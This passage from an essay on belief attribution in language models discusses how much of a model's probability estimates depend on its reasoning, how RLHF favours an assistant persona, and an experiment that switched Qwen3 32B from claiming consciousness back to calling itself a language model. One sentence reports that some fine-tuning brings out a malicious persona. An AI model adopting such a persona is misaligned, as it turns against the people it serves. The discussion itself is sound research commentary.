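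Smolin and Wilder measured part of what is in dispute. They had Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2 reason about each case five times, then drew five separate probability estimates after each piece of reasoning. About half the variance in the estimates for a case came from which reasoning the model wrote. For example, if half the pieces of reasoning led to estimates averaging 20% and the other half to estimates averaging 40%, with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points around each average, the reasoning would account for exactly half the variance.

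That figure leaves out the differences between cases, such as the higher risk for an older patient, and the separate runs tended to agree on those differences. Answers given after one piece of reasoning predicted answers given after another fairly well, but answers that shared the same reasoning usually predicted each other better. For these tasks, the weights determine roughly what the model believes about a case, but its exact belief also depends on the conversation.

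RLHF most directly affects a model's personas. A base model can continue either an astronomy textbook or a flat-earther's blog, so no single set of beliefs predicts both continuations. According to the account that Beckmann and Butlin adopt, RLHF and similar training leave the model able to produce many characters but make one, the helpful assistant, far more likely. If so, RLHF could make a single set of beliefs predict more of the model's behaviour without teaching it any facts. The experiment with checkpoints could test whether beliefs inferred from one conversation predict answers in another better after RLHF than before.

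The assistant isn't the only stable character, though. Some fine-tuning and some conversations bring out a malicious persona, and others lead a model to insist that it is conscious. Beckmann and Butlin therefore take seriously the idea that each persona is a separate mind. They don't count every role as a persona. They treat Charles Darwin as a shallower role because the model's internal signals of truth stayed largely intact while it played him.

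In a small experiment, researchers continued a conversation in which Qwen3 32B had started describing itself as conscious. When they asked the model who it was, it answered "ghost in the machine" all ten times. They then changed only the stored results from its own earlier turns, shifting them towards the assistant persona, and it called itself a language model all ten times. The persona evidently depends partly on these stored results. This was a single conversation with one model, but it suggests that personas and conversations are hard to separate.

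One objection is that a persona is more like a personality than a person. Phineas Gage, a nineteenth-century railway worker, changed greatly after an iron rod went through his brain, but people usually regard him as the same man. A model that changes persona halfway through a conversation also keeps access to everything stored before the change, so the new persona can still use a birthday the user mentioned earlier.

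An interpretationist may attribute some beliefs to the model as a whole and others only to the model in a particular conversation or persona. The belief that Canberra is Australia's capital predicts answers in nearly every conversation, so it makes sense to attribute it to the whole model. A belief about the user's birthday predicts answers only in the conversation where the user mentioned it, and the model's belief that it is conscious may predict answers only while a particular persona is active.
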